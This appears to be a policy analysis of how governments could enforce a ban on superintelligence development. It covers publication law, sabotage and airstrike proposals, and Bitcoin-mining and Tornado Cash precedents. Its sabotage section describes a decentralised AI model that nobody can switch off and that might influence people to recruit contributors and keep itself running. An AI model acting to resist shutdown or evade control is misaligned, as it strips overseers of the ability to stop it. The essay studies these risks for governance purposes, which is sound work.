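The plan assumes that AI research needs scarce human experts, an assumption that weakens as AI systems take over parts of the work.

Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some major technology companies already credited AI with writing a substantial fraction of their code. They also cited independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI would automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

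A small team with capable AI systems could do work that once took a much larger one, so it would have fewer people to recruit and fewer who might report it. The number of specialists would also become a worse guide to how much research is going on, and inspectors would find copies of a program far harder to count than people.

Research also involves choosing experiments and judging their results, so an AI system that writes code is not enough for frontier research. Heavy use of AI could also expose a secret team. If each member of a team of ten used $2,000 of AI a day, the team would spend $5 million over 250 working days, and its AI provider would almost certainly notice. The team could avoid the provider by running a downloadable model on its own chips, though that model would be weaker.

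Even so, the treaty's plan for chips already in use may need revising. It lets people run existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI became able to automate a substantial part of its own development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which "would require more invasive measures". Inspectors would need to know what people ask AI systems to do. AI companies already screen requests for signs of biological weapons work, but a request to speed up a training program looks like everyday programming.

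Automating AI research could also make the limits lose their effect faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that algorithmic progress comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. If AI systems double the pace of discovery, the same drop takes one year, and governments have half as long to find the smaller clusters.

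### Would investment limits and stigma be enough?

In 2026 several AI safety researchers argued on LessWrong about whether a research ban would need mass surveillance. Adam Scholl, a researcher at Missing Measures, started the debate by writing that it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. Scholl supported banning AI data centres to gain time, but expected someone to build superintelligence eventually unless governments adopted controls far more invasive than nuclear inspections.

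The main reply appears to come from Oliver Habryka, the defender of signed code, who argued that nobody can train a superintelligence on a laptop until researchers discover how, and that governments can stop the research long before then. He was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, because independent researchers would not reach superintelligence soon on their own. He also argued that if most people saw building superintelligence as shameful, few talented people would want to do it and few investors would pay for it. He accepted that this stigma might one day fade and leave the world much less time, but denied that preventing this required an Orwellian state.

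Nick Tarleton disagreed. He argued that a ban on AI research would have to restrict more speech in practice than restrictions on nuclear weapons research do, because many people would want to work on AI in their spare time and few want to improve nuclear weapons. He also thought that someone might find a much more efficient kind of AI through theory alone, which would leave no trace in chip registries or electricity bills. Another commenter pointed out that small experiments can test new algorithms, so governments would have to suppress the research or its publication. Habryka agreed that they would have to suppress some of it, as they do for nuclear weapons.

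A commenter with a background in physics, probably the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose PhD covered laser physics, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Lasers can enrich uranium for bombs, and the commenter believed that scientists anywhere are free to study and publish the underlying physics, even though it might one day lead to a cheap enrichment method that is hard to detect. Authorities step in only when someone starts building an enrichment system. Habryka's side accepted this and proposed the same for AI. Officials would leave computer scientists alone until one tried to publish a method that, say, doubled training performance, and would then visit that person.

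Laser enrichment suggests that this model is not very safe. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns in *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* that a laser enrichment plant could fit inside an industrial warehouse and use little electricity. Its lasers also have ordinary uses in medicine and manufacturing. Decades of open research have therefore brought closer the kind of plant that inspectors find hardest to detect. Inspectors at least have a fallback, because a bomb-maker still needs uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is chips, and more efficient training reduces how many a developer needs.

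Stigma has sometimes restrained scientists. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary limits on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some of the most dangerous. But they were a small group, and most of them were worried about the risks. One participant in the LessWrong thread said that people can easily persuade themselves that superintelligence would be wonderful to build, but almost no one thinks that about a pandemic.

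A strong stigma might also bring back surveillance in another form. havequick, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an argument that moral stigma has an advantage over a police state because it "automatically imposes the panopticon", as people would watch their friends, relatives and colleagues and report anyone who broke the taboo. Many people would find this at least as oppressive, and neighbours are poor judges of whether a programmer is working on a banned algorithm.

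Habryka's view seems more convincing for the next several years and Tarleton's for the longer term. Cutting off investment would stop the largest experiments, and if progress depends heavily on scale, small groups would advance much more slowly than the field does today. But a sudden jump in training efficiency would make surveillance necessary. Habryka conceded that such a jump was possible and that it might be worth giving up substantial civil liberties to guard against one.

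### Nuclear secrets, a magazine and encryption code

Even the milder version of the ban would require stopping some papers from being published. American law has three main precedents for this, but each supports such a rule less than it first appears to.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, still in force, makes information about designing nuclear weapons secret by default. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law covers it from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Congress could write a similar law for training methods. But in 1946 the government had run the bomb project itself and controlled most of what anyone knew. Companies and universities develop AI and have published their methods for years. Officials would also have to rule constantly on borderline cases, as the National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets, and far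 more people produce such cases in AI.

A court tested the born-secret rule in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

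The case suggests that a judge might block a paper on AI training if the danger seemed grave enough. But the government would have a harder argument to make. A hydrogen bomb is a weapon, while a method that halves the cost of training also helps people build translation software, and any catastrophe would depend on several uncertain further steps. The case also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little when other people can work out the same thing. Researchers often arrive at similar training methods independently, and today a single upload would make a method available worldwide.

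*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is the closest match, because it concerned computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and said he needed a licence to put the code where foreigners could read it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and didn't provide for proper review by a court.

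A rule that made researchers get permission before publishing training code would have similar problems. The treaty lets the Research Controls division change its definition of restricted research as conditions change. That flexibility makes sense in a fast-moving field, but it closely resembles the discretion that the judges rejected. A law with precise definitions, short deadlines and a right of appeal would be more likely to survive a court challenge. The government could not use the treaty to avoid the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override the Constitution.

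But *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The original judges had also stressed that their ruling did not protect all software. Scher and colleagues cite the old encryption controls as a precedent for restricting AI research, but those controls are equally a warning, because the government largely gave them up after years of lawsuits and public opposition.

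Regulating what researchers do is legally safer for a government than regulating what they write. It can refuse to fund a line of research, require a licence for large experiments, or forbid companies to run them. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin with funding and publication. In the United States, it would be easier to start with funding and large experiments, and Habryka expects most of the benefit to come from restricting those. But small experiments and theoretical papers, which a decentralised network could use, would remain largely unrestricted.

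## Sabotage and force against a run in progress

If a dangerous training run is already under way, a government can try to spoil it from inside, sabotage it or destroy the machines. Force might stop a large data centre in a hostile country, but it would risk starting a war. Force is poorly suited to stopping a decentralised network, because the machines are spread across many countries and each is worth little. A court order would stop most of today's networks more easily.

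### A model that nobody can switch off

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) calls the "no-off problem" the most serious long-term risk of the kind of network that Pluralis wants to build. A few people can cut a data centre's power or internet connection. But a decentralised model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it, so to stop it, the participants would all have to agree to withdraw at about the same time.

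Long expects a model's owners to be reluctant to give it up, because the network pays them and a more capable model earns more. They would therefore be least willing to give up the most powerful model. Stopping the run would also require newcomers to turn down the money. A model that was good at influencing people might even recruit contributors, and Long points out that it would not need to be self-aware to do this.

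But if a network pays its participants, a government could also attack its funding. Renting a machine powerful enough to join Covenant-72B's run costs about $1,200 a day, so most participants would probably soon leave if a government blocked the payments or stopped customers from buying the model's services. Unpaid volunteers would be harder to drive away, but Long argues that volunteers alone cannot match the computing power of the big companies.

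Long also suggests that outsiders could wreck a run from within by repeatedly joining and contributing bad updates. Whether this works depends on how carefully the network checks contributions. In 2024 there was no practical way to prove that a contributor had done its share of a frontier training run correctly, partly because rounding makes the same calculation come out slightly differently each time. A network can instead ask contributors for a deposit, check some of their work and destroy the deposits of those who cheat. But a government might be willing to lose a lot of money to stop a dangerous run. If networks learn to check everything with little extra computation, this option disappears, and physically disrupting communications may be the only one left.

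Either method might only delay the run. After an attack, a network could restart from a saved copy, as INTELLECT-1's team did when it lost several servers. A communications blackout would have to be long, because nodes in low-communication training mostly work alone. If the authorities could not tell which connections belonged to the run, they would have to cut off whole regions in every country with enough machines to continue the run. That would be far worse for the public than the cap on internet speeds that Rahman rejected as extreme.

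Long still believes that decentralised training would make frontier AI safer overall, because everyone could see the training data and methods, no single company would control the model, and nobody could copy the whole model and remove its safeguards. Openness is an advantage over a secret project, though it helps less if the people who notice a danger cannot stop the run. A network like Covenant-72B's, where every participant held the whole model, would also lack the protection against copying.

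### Airstrikes on rogue data centres

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known proposal for using force in TIME on 29 March 2023. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He thought this was far too little, because he expected a superhumanly smart AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone.

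He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. The limit on computing power would fall as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return.

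The argument is consistent if one accepts the premise. A country that refuses to sign would endanger everyone else, so the ban cannot depend on its consent. Yudkowsky also thought that the members should announce the threat well in advance. If Russia expected the United States, Britain and China to back down when they were in fact determined to strike, the two sides could end up in a war that a clear warning would have prevented, even if the data centre was harmless.

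Some critics accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence, and others of wanting nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied over the next two days that lawful force is different from unlawful violence, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He agreed with critics that most treaties bind only their signatories. He wrote that attacking a country outside the agreement would be "extraordinary" but had precedents, such as Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor.

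Yudkowsky believes that without that attack Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians disagree about this, because Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. A government that lost a data centre might react the same way, and low-communication training would help it spread out its training and hide it.

The proposal was far outside the Overton window. The day after it appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, about Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter. Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery and said the administration had "a comprehensive process in place".

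In The Independent, Asher (2023) reported the exchange under a headline that began "Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks". People were laughing at a question about the danger itself, since Doocy had not mentioned airstrikes. A government that does not take the danger seriously is very unlikely to bomb anyone to prevent it.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his measures might cause. The headline is harsh, since he proposed conventional strikes, but it has some basis because he had written that governments should prioritise preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

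One press briefing and a few articles are limited evidence, and they appeared when most politicians had barely considered the subject. But Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the proposal either.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discussed attacks on data centres in the language of military strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that the great powers already have the means to stop each other from building a superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

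Their reasoning is that a country racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate the others. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project early, and a government that expects them to do so has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation:

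1. Intelligence agencies spy on the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade the training, so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks damage the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Military forces attack the data centre or the power plants that serve it.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They consider the fourth step "likely unnecessary". They also deny advocating attacks, and compare their work to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments make the ladder clear to each other, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

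*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats sabotage as a possible way to hold back dangerous AI. The precedents it lists include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The record is mixed, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

The main criticism is that the threats could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that covert sabotage may stop working as AI improves surveillance. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues, who partly anticipated this problem, want governments to prepare more kinds of cyberattack so that they need not resort to missiles, and to agree not to fortify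 their data centres. More kinds of cyberattack would help only while attackers stay ahead of defenders, and an agreement not to fortify data centres requires the kind of trust that deterrence is supposed to replace.

Decentralised training also creates a difficulty for this kind of deterrence, which, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, is stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments cannot realistically protect a giant data centre. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

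A government could spread the run over many ordinary sites, so that training continued after the loss of any one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues mention less centralised development only as something for "the far future", although Google's newest version of DiLoCo already lets training continue when a node fails. Missiles would be much less useful against a run spread out in this way, but a cyberattack might still reach every site at once, because they all run the same software.

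### Enforcement under the MIRI treaty

MIRI's treaty would make force an agreed last resort. Scher and colleagues say that enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They add, without giving details, that countries could then use other means to disrupt the development of superintelligence.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more explicit. It allows "Protective Actions" against any country or other actor that is developing superintelligence or is about to. These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

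Under the draft, such attacks must be necessary and proportionate, and a member may not use them to seize territory or overthrow a government. The attacker doesn't need permission, but it must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. It can delay this statement for security reasons. A 15-member council reviews the action and can call for sanctions if it finds the attack unjustified.

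Other members promise not to retaliate, but the most likely target is a country outside the treaty, which the promise does not bind. The draft justifies pre-emptive attacks by citing the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so the argument needs a much broader reading of the law than many governments accept.

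A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Even after it leaves, it can be attacked if there is credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence. This makes it very hard to escape the treaty's limits by leaving. MIRI presumably intends this, but many governments would find it difficult to accept.

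Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that the treaty leaves too little time to respond, because it lets countries keep their chips. Suppose that a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s. At full speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

Sanctions rarely work that fast. If governments had destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues reply that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the treaty should be enough, and that keeping the chips preserves the benefits of existing AI. Judging by the calculation, governments would also have to be willing to use force at short notice.

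The website's draft also presumes that any unauthorised run above the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. A similar but larger project could therefore qualify as a military target, although the proportionality requirement should rule out bombing it.

### Which runs could force actually stop?

All these proposals are best suited to a state with a large, visible data centre. Even then, neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so cyberattacks are the more realistic threat between them. Bombing a weaker country would be less dangerous, but such a country usually has to import its chips, and an export ban or sanctions might work well enough. Airstrikes therefore have a fairly narrow role, against a government that already has the chips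 and does not give in to economic pressure.

Bombing makes no sense against a company that hides a large run by splitting it between cloud providers, because the chips belong to the providers and serve many other customers. Once investigators identify the company's accounts, the providers can close them. If the company uses its own small sites, the police can seize the equipment, provided the local government cooperates. The difficult part is finding the sites, and military force does not help with that.

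An open network is an even worse target. INTELLECT-1 ran on servers on three continents, and attacking a similar network could mean bombing offices in friendly countries to destroy a few machines in each. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built far from cities so that an attack would not endanger residents, but a network's machines may be in the middle of a city. The network might also keep running after an attack, since machines dropped out of Pluralis's run about 15 times a day and others replaced them.

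Deterrence would not work well either, because it depends on a leader who can weigh the threat and call off the project, which a leaderless network lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues consider terrorists and other "rogue actors" less predictable than states, so they would try to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from these actors rather than rely on deterrence. Most contributors to an open network are not terrorists, but the same approach makes more sense for them than threats of military action.

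Today's networks have people in charge. Prime Intellect, Pluralis, Nous Research and Macrocosmos are companies that publish their work under their own names, and their runs still depend on a central machine or service. A government with jurisdiction over these companies could order them to stop, fine them or prosecute their managers. American prosecutors have already charged people behind other decentralised software. The government could also order data centres to stop renting machines to participants. These measures would be less effective if a network could run without a company or a central server, and they would not reach participants in countries that refused to help.

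## China's Bitcoin mining ban and the Tornado Cash sanctions

China and the United States have both tried to suppress computing that has no central owner. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, which drove much of the industry abroad but did not end it at home. In 2022 the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The sanctions sharply reduced its use, although the program kept running. Decentralised training would be easier to disrupt than mining in most respects, but a ban on it would have to be far more complete.

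### Where the mining went

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. About every ten minutes, one miner finds a valid answer, adds a batch of payments to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate. Analysts measure it in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

In April 2021 China did 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to K33's *China failed to ban bitcoin mining* (2022). China's share had been shrinking for a year, as The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* reports, but it was still by far the largest mining country.

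In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Within weeks Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and other regions ordered mines to close, and Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying them. In September the authorities declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. Beijing imposed the ban to protect financial stability and save energy, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

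World mining fell at once. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point at 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, about 70% below the level before the ban. That probably exaggerates the loss, because analysts infer the hashrate from how often miners solve the puzzle, which varies by chance from day to day. The centre's national figures imply an average of about 120 EH/s in both June and August, roughly 40% below the level before the ban.

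By 21 December 2021 the total was back to 193.64 EH/s, almost its old level, and in February 2022 it reached a record high. Capacity in the United States rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. Many miners also moved to Kazakhstan, which had 18% of world mining by August 2021. Power cuts followed, and the Kazakh government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered mines.

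### How miners hid from the statistics

| Date | China's reported share | Reported capacity in China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | At most about 90 EH/s |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21% | 40 EH/s |
| October 2025 | 14% | 145 EH/s |

Bitcoin mining in China almost certainly never fell to zero, though the Cambridge centre's figures showed that it did. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share out the coins. The centre got its figures from four pools, which reported where their members' internet connections seemed to come from. A miner who connects through a proxy server abroad therefore appears to be abroad. The centre's map showed Germany with 3% of world mining and Ireland with 2%, though the centre knew of no significant mines in either country.

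Nobody could have built 30 EH/s of hidden mines in a single month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many Chinese miners more likely kept mining throughout, first behind foreign proxies and later, once they felt safer, behind Chinese ones. A nearby proxy is slightly more profitable because a miner whose solution arrives late may lose the reward. Many of these miners ran small, scattered sites on off-grid electricity.

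The newest estimates have the same weakness, and they differ. Hashrate Index, a data provider, ranked China third in the world in October 2025, with 14% of global hashrate, or 145 EH/s, according to Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. CryptoQuant, another provider, estimated 15% to 20%, according to TodayOnChain's *China Returns as Third Largest BTC Mining Hub With a 14% Share*. Sales figures from Canaan, which makes mining machines, don't depend on internet addresses. The company got more than half of its revenue from China in a recent quarter, compared with 2.8% in 2022, according to HackerNoon's *China Regains 14 Percent of Global Bitcoin Mining Share in Surprise Revival*.

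If these figures are roughly right, China now does more mining illegally than it did legally before the ban. It may not have more machines, because newer ones guess much faster. World mining has also grown far beyond its old level, passing 1,000 EH/s in late 2025 before slipping to about 868 by late July 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) attributes that decline to poor profits and to miners handing their power supplies to AI data centres.

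China has one of the world's most powerful police states, so the revival of mining there would be strong evidence that such bans fail if the authorities were clearly trying to stop it. But HackerNoon suggests that they may be tolerating it, and some provinces have cheap electricity to spare. The later figures are better evidence of what happens when enforcement slackens than of what Beijing could achieve if it thought that mining endangered the country's survival.

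### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash runs mainly on Ethereum, where every payment is public. It hides the link between sender and recipient.

1. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool. The deposit includes a code that the user's computer has derived from a secret number.
2. The program adds the code to a public list. Nobody can work out the secret from it.
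3. Later, the user submits a mathematical proof of knowing the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one.
4. The program pays the same amount to a new address.

Tornado Cash needs many depositors to hide which deposit a withdrawal came from. If a thousand people have paid into the pool, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit, but if only one person has, the match is obvious.

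Tornado Cash's developers uploaded it in 2019 and gave up control of its pools in 2020. After that, nobody could alter or remove the pools, including the developers, according to the appeals court ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024).

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash*, 2022).

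### How far its use fell

Use of Tornado Cash fell steeply after the sanctions, though researchers disagree about how steeply and how much money stayed in the pools. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits dropped by about 83%, but 487 addresses still deposited ether worth about $63 million in the first eight weeks. The official website was gone, but people with some technical skill could still send commands to the program directly.

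Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tracked Tornado Cash on Ethereum until the end of 2023. Its average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and its total transactions fell by 72%. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, covered three networks until June 2025 and found that Tornado Cash activity on each fell by more than 90% within a month of the sanctions. Two of the three had weaker ties to the United States, but many of their users relied on the same digital wallets, whose makers had blocked Tornado Cash or added warnings.

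The studies conflict most over the money in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that the balance recovered to at least its old level in every Ethereum pool except the largest, and concluded that the program still worked. Cristodaro and colleagues found that Ethereum's pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. The largest pool holds most of the money, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. Neither study can show how many users switched to other tools, so the fall in money laundering may have been smaller than the fall in use.

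The sanctions worked mostly through intermediaries. Exchanges blocked payments linked to Tornado Cash, and Ethermine, a large Ethereum mining pool, stopped processing them. Ethereum later changed its design, and specialist firms called builders took over assembling payments into batches. Brownworth and colleagues found that 12 builders assembled about 79% of all batches. Some large builders began excluding Tornado Cash payments after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, and two firms then accounted for over half of the batches that still included them. Those batches paid lower fees on average, so profit was apparently not the firms' motive.

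Enough firms kept processing payments for them to get through, but a supposedly leaderless system had come to depend on very few firms. The decentralised training runs of 2024 to 2026 depended on even fewer, since each needed a particular company or server to keep working.

### The courts and the developers

The sanctions rested on a law that lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest. Six users sued, and in November 2024 an appeals court ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools were not property, because nobody could own or control them or keep others out. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals judges rejected a lower court's comparison of the program to a vending machine because a vending machine has an owner.

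The Treasury did not appeal. Its sanctions office took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025 but kept Roman Semenov, one of the founders, on it (OFAC, 2025). Cristodaro and colleagues found that use recovered little or not at all over the next three months.

The ruling did not protect the developers. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* points out that it left prosecutors' powers largely intact. Stone (2026), in *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?*, describes where the cases stood in December 2026:

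- Alexey Pertsev, whom Dutch authorities arrested within days of the sanctions, received five years and four months for money laundering in May 2024. He has been out of prison with an ankle monitor since February 2025 while he appeals.
- An American jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions, and prosecutors will retry him on those in April 2027. He has asked the judge to throw out the conviction.
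- American prosecutors charged Semenov in 2023, and there is no public news of his case.

The two founders of Samourai Wallet, another tool for hiding payments, pleaded guilty to the same licensing offence as Storm and received prison sentences of five and four years. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the man who ran Bitcoin Fog, an older mixing service. The judges accepted forensic evidence linking him to the service, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, so anonymity is not a reliable defence for people who run such services.

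### Why training is easier to disrupt than mining

Bitcoin mining recovers from a crackdown partly because the remaining miners earn more. The network issues new coins at about the same rate however many machines take part, so when Chinese miners shut down, everyone else received a larger share. A training network offers no similar reward to those who stay, and if half its machines leave, the others must work about twice as long to finish the model.

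Miners also receive their coins quickly and can sell them anywhere. Contributors to a training run depend on sponsors, future customers or a token whose price reflects the network's prospects. Governments can damage those prospects. Tornado Cash has a token that lets holders vote on some of its features. Brownworth and colleagues found that the token's market value fell about 60% within days of the sanctions. A similar fall in Bittensor's token would have cut the pay of everyone training Covenant-72B, while the rent on their machines stayed the same.

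A miner exchanges only short messages with a pool and can disconnect for a day without spoiling anyone else's work. Machines in a training run have to combine their results again and again. In Covenant-72B's run, each machine uploaded up to a gigabyte in every round of about 21 minutes:

110 million bits per second × 70 seconds ÷ 8 ≈ 0.96 billion bytes

Internet providers would still struggle to spot this among ordinary traffic, but the need to coordinate gives a government servers and organisers to pursue.

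Decentralised training networks would also find it harder to replace hardware than Bitcoin miners did. Chinese miners could keep buying new machines from manufacturers such as Canaan, whereas AI chips are expensive, come from a few companies and are already subject to export controls. A training network that lost its chips to a police raid would have to outbid AI companies for replacements.

### Why a training ban would have to work better

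Sichuan could target Bitcoin mining through the electricity supply because mines use so much power. AI hardware draws about a tenth as much power as Bitcoin machines of the same value, so a hidden training site is harder to find from its electricity use.

AI chips also have many legal uses, whereas Bitcoin mining machines can only mine. An inspector who found a room full of GPUs would have to examine the software to tell whether they were being used for illegal training or for work such as film rendering or weather forecasting.

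China's mining ban differs most from a ban on dangerous AI models in what counts as success. China could regard its ban as partly successful while a fifth of world mining remained in the country, because mining does harm roughly in proportion to its size. A ban on dangerous models fails if a single network trains and releases one. Anyone could then copy the file, and nobody could recall it, just as nobody could delete Tornado Cash's pools.

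A partial crackdown would therefore mostly buy time. Suppose that it cut a training network's computing power by 90%, about the largest fall measured for Tornado Cash, and that the network then went back to growing fivefold a year. The delay would be:

ln(10) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years

The network might not recover at all. Tornado Cash did not, but its users had a special reason to stay away, because each departure made the service less useful to the others. A training network would have a milder version of this problem, because a slower run attracts fewer contributors.

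### One country, all major countries, or named people

China's experience suggests that a ban in one country mainly moves the activity elsewhere. China had more mining machines than any other country, yet world mining recovered within six months, even though miners had to ship their equipment abroad or buy new machines. An open training network could react faster by recruiting people in other countries who already own chips, but it might not find enough of them. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a strict American ban that covered their data centres abroad would leave a network with much less to draw on than China's ban left Bitcoin.

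No government has tested a ban across all major countries. Such a ban would remove most of the refuges that saved Bitcoin, though Kazakhstan's brief mining boom shows how quickly a smaller country can become one. Even within China, the mining ban left about 40 EH/s running in January 2022, or at least 44% of the earlier capacity, although miners could leave the country. MIRI's highest guess for the chips that would escape its treaty is 500,000 H100-equivalents, only a few per cent of the world's AI chips. To keep losses that low, governments would have to enforce the treaty many times more effectively than China enforced its mining ban. This is more plausible for AI chips than for mining machines because AI chips are scarce, but probably only if the authorities kept up the effort for decades.

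The effect of prosecuting named people is hard to measure, since Pertsev's arrest came in the same week as the sanctions and both may have deterred users. The pools kept running after his arrest because they needed nobody to maintain them. A training run needs people to keep it going, at least with current methods, so arrests would probably disrupt it more than they disrupted Tornado Cash.

Prosecutors were able to charge the developers of Tornado Cash under existing laws against money laundering and unlicensed money transmission, but no comparable American law forbids contributing to a large training run. The government has also become more cautious about prosecuting developers. According to Stone, a senior Justice Department official announced in August 2025 that the department would stop bringing one of the licensing charges against people who write truly decentralised software and never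 hold users' money, unless they had criminal intent. A later administration could reverse that policy, but a ban on training would still need a new law.

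## What lawmakers and voters have accepted and refused

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have accepted rules requiring the largest AI developers to disclose what they are doing. They have not limited how many chips a private owner may keep, and Montana has made such a limit harder to impose. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down, but pollsters do not seem to have asked what people would give up for a slowdown.

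### Laws that start at a compute threshold

The first American rule of this kind was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. As Rahman describes it, developers had to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and disclose how they managed its security and risks. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. The order also made owners report large clusters, but it counted only machines in a single data centre that had very fast links and could together reach 10²⁰ FLOP per second. In H100s, that is:

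10²⁰ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000

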